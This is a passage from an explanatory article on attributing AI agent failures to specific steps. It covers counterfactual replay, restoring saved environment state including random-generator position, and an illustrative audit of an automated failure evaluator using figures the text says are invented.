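If a fix succeeds much more often than the placebo, it improves this agent's chances from this point in the run, but that doesn't show that the error began there. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either having it read the policy or correcting the refund can repair the run. A developer who wants to prevent the error in future runs needs to know about step 5, but replay alone gives no reason to choose it over step 40.

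A successful replay, like a successful retry, does not verify the written explanation. This benchmark scores only the replacement action, so a model that proposes the right action for the wrong reason gets full credit.

Replay can sometimes distinguish between explanations that imply different fixes. If the save had not finished, pressing Ctrl+S again and waiting should help, but if the agent used the wrong command, only "Save As" should help. Trying each fix five times would give strong evidence for one explanation over the other.

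A failed fix is weaker evidence because, even if the diagnosis is correct, the run may contain a second error or the agent may have ignored the fix. In *ReplayRCA*, no model's fix worked for five of the 62 runs, possibly because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

All of this depends on restoring the right state. If a developer deletes the keystroke from the agent's history but leaves the overwritten presentation on the disk, the agent continues in a situation that could never have occurred. Omitting the position of the random number generator from the saved state can also change what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The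 restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. All the differences disappeared once the saved states included the generator's position.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing a restored copy with the original run before changing anything, because comparing two restored copies would never have exposed this problem. In their experiment, the differences never affected the final result, so a developer who checked only for success would also have missed them. The effect on a real agent is unknown.

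Some systems can't be restored, for example because the agent has sent an email or a website has changed. An option that takes less work is to test only the next decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run up to a certain step fixed, changes what the model sees there, and examines its next action. This avoids unrelated differences later in the run, but it can't show whether the task would have succeeded.

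### An audit of one evaluator

Suppose a company wants to use an evaluator like *GUIDE* on its office agent. It has 2,000 runs, each with 60 steps divided into six subtasks. The evaluator has marked 1,200 of the 12,000 subtasks as failed. The results below are invented.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 100 reported failures and 300 reported successes | 84 failures are real, 66 of them with the right cause; 3 successes contain an error |
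| Injected faults | 100 clean runs and a faulty version of each, with five fault types | The evaluator flags 88 faulty and 4 clean runs |
| Shortcuts | The 100 faulty runs and 40 natural failures | It names the right subtask in 80 and 24; always naming the last subtask is right in 30 and 14 |
| Replay | The 40 natural failures, each resumed five times with the fix and five times without | 58% of attempts succeed with the fix and 20% without |

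The human review takes about ten steps of reading per subtask, or 4,000 of the 120,000 steps. It suggests that 1,008 of the reported failures are real and that the evaluator missed about 108 errors, for a sensitivity of 90%. Because the sample contained only three missed errors, the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 310, and the sensitivity could be as low as 76%. That estimate is good enough to show roughly how common errors are in this agent's work, but developers should still check reported successes where one missed error would be serious. Since only 66 of the 100 reported causes are right, a developer should also read the run before changing the agent.

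Paired discrimination is 0.88 − 0.04 = 0.84, but the 0.88 is an average over five types of fault. Suppose the evaluator caught all 20 faults of each of four types, but only eight of the 20 cases where the agent overwrote a file. The company could use the evaluator to screen for the first four types, although 20 out of 20 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%. For overwritten files, the company should add a script that compares the original before and after the run. If the agent improved until only 5% of its runs were faulty, about half of the evaluator's flags would be false alarms, so a person would have to confirm each flag before anyone acted on it.

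The evaluator beats the last-subtask rule on both injected and natural faults, so position alone doesn't explain its accuracy. But that accuracy drops from 80% on injected faults to 60% on natural ones, and the company should plan with the lower figure. An accuracy of 60% is enough to decide where a developer looks first, as long as the developer keeps looking if the named subtask is fine.

The fixes raise the success rate by 38 percentage points. Judging by the intervals in *ReplayRCA*, 40 runs leave a margin of about 13 points either way, so the benefit is real. The company could let the agent retry failed tasks with the evaluator's advice wherever it can restore the files first. This result would not justify adding the advice to the agent's permanent instructions, because the test covered only runs that had already failed and did not measure any harm the advice might do to runs that would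 have succeeded without it.

These permissions expire when the system changes. Mohammadi ran the same model with the same instructions two months later, on a newer version of the software that serves it. The evaluator that saw only the reply flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33. The company can repeat the injected-fault test after every update with little work, because the labels already exist. If the agent changes, people have to review a new random sample, since the new agent may make errors that nobody thought to inject.
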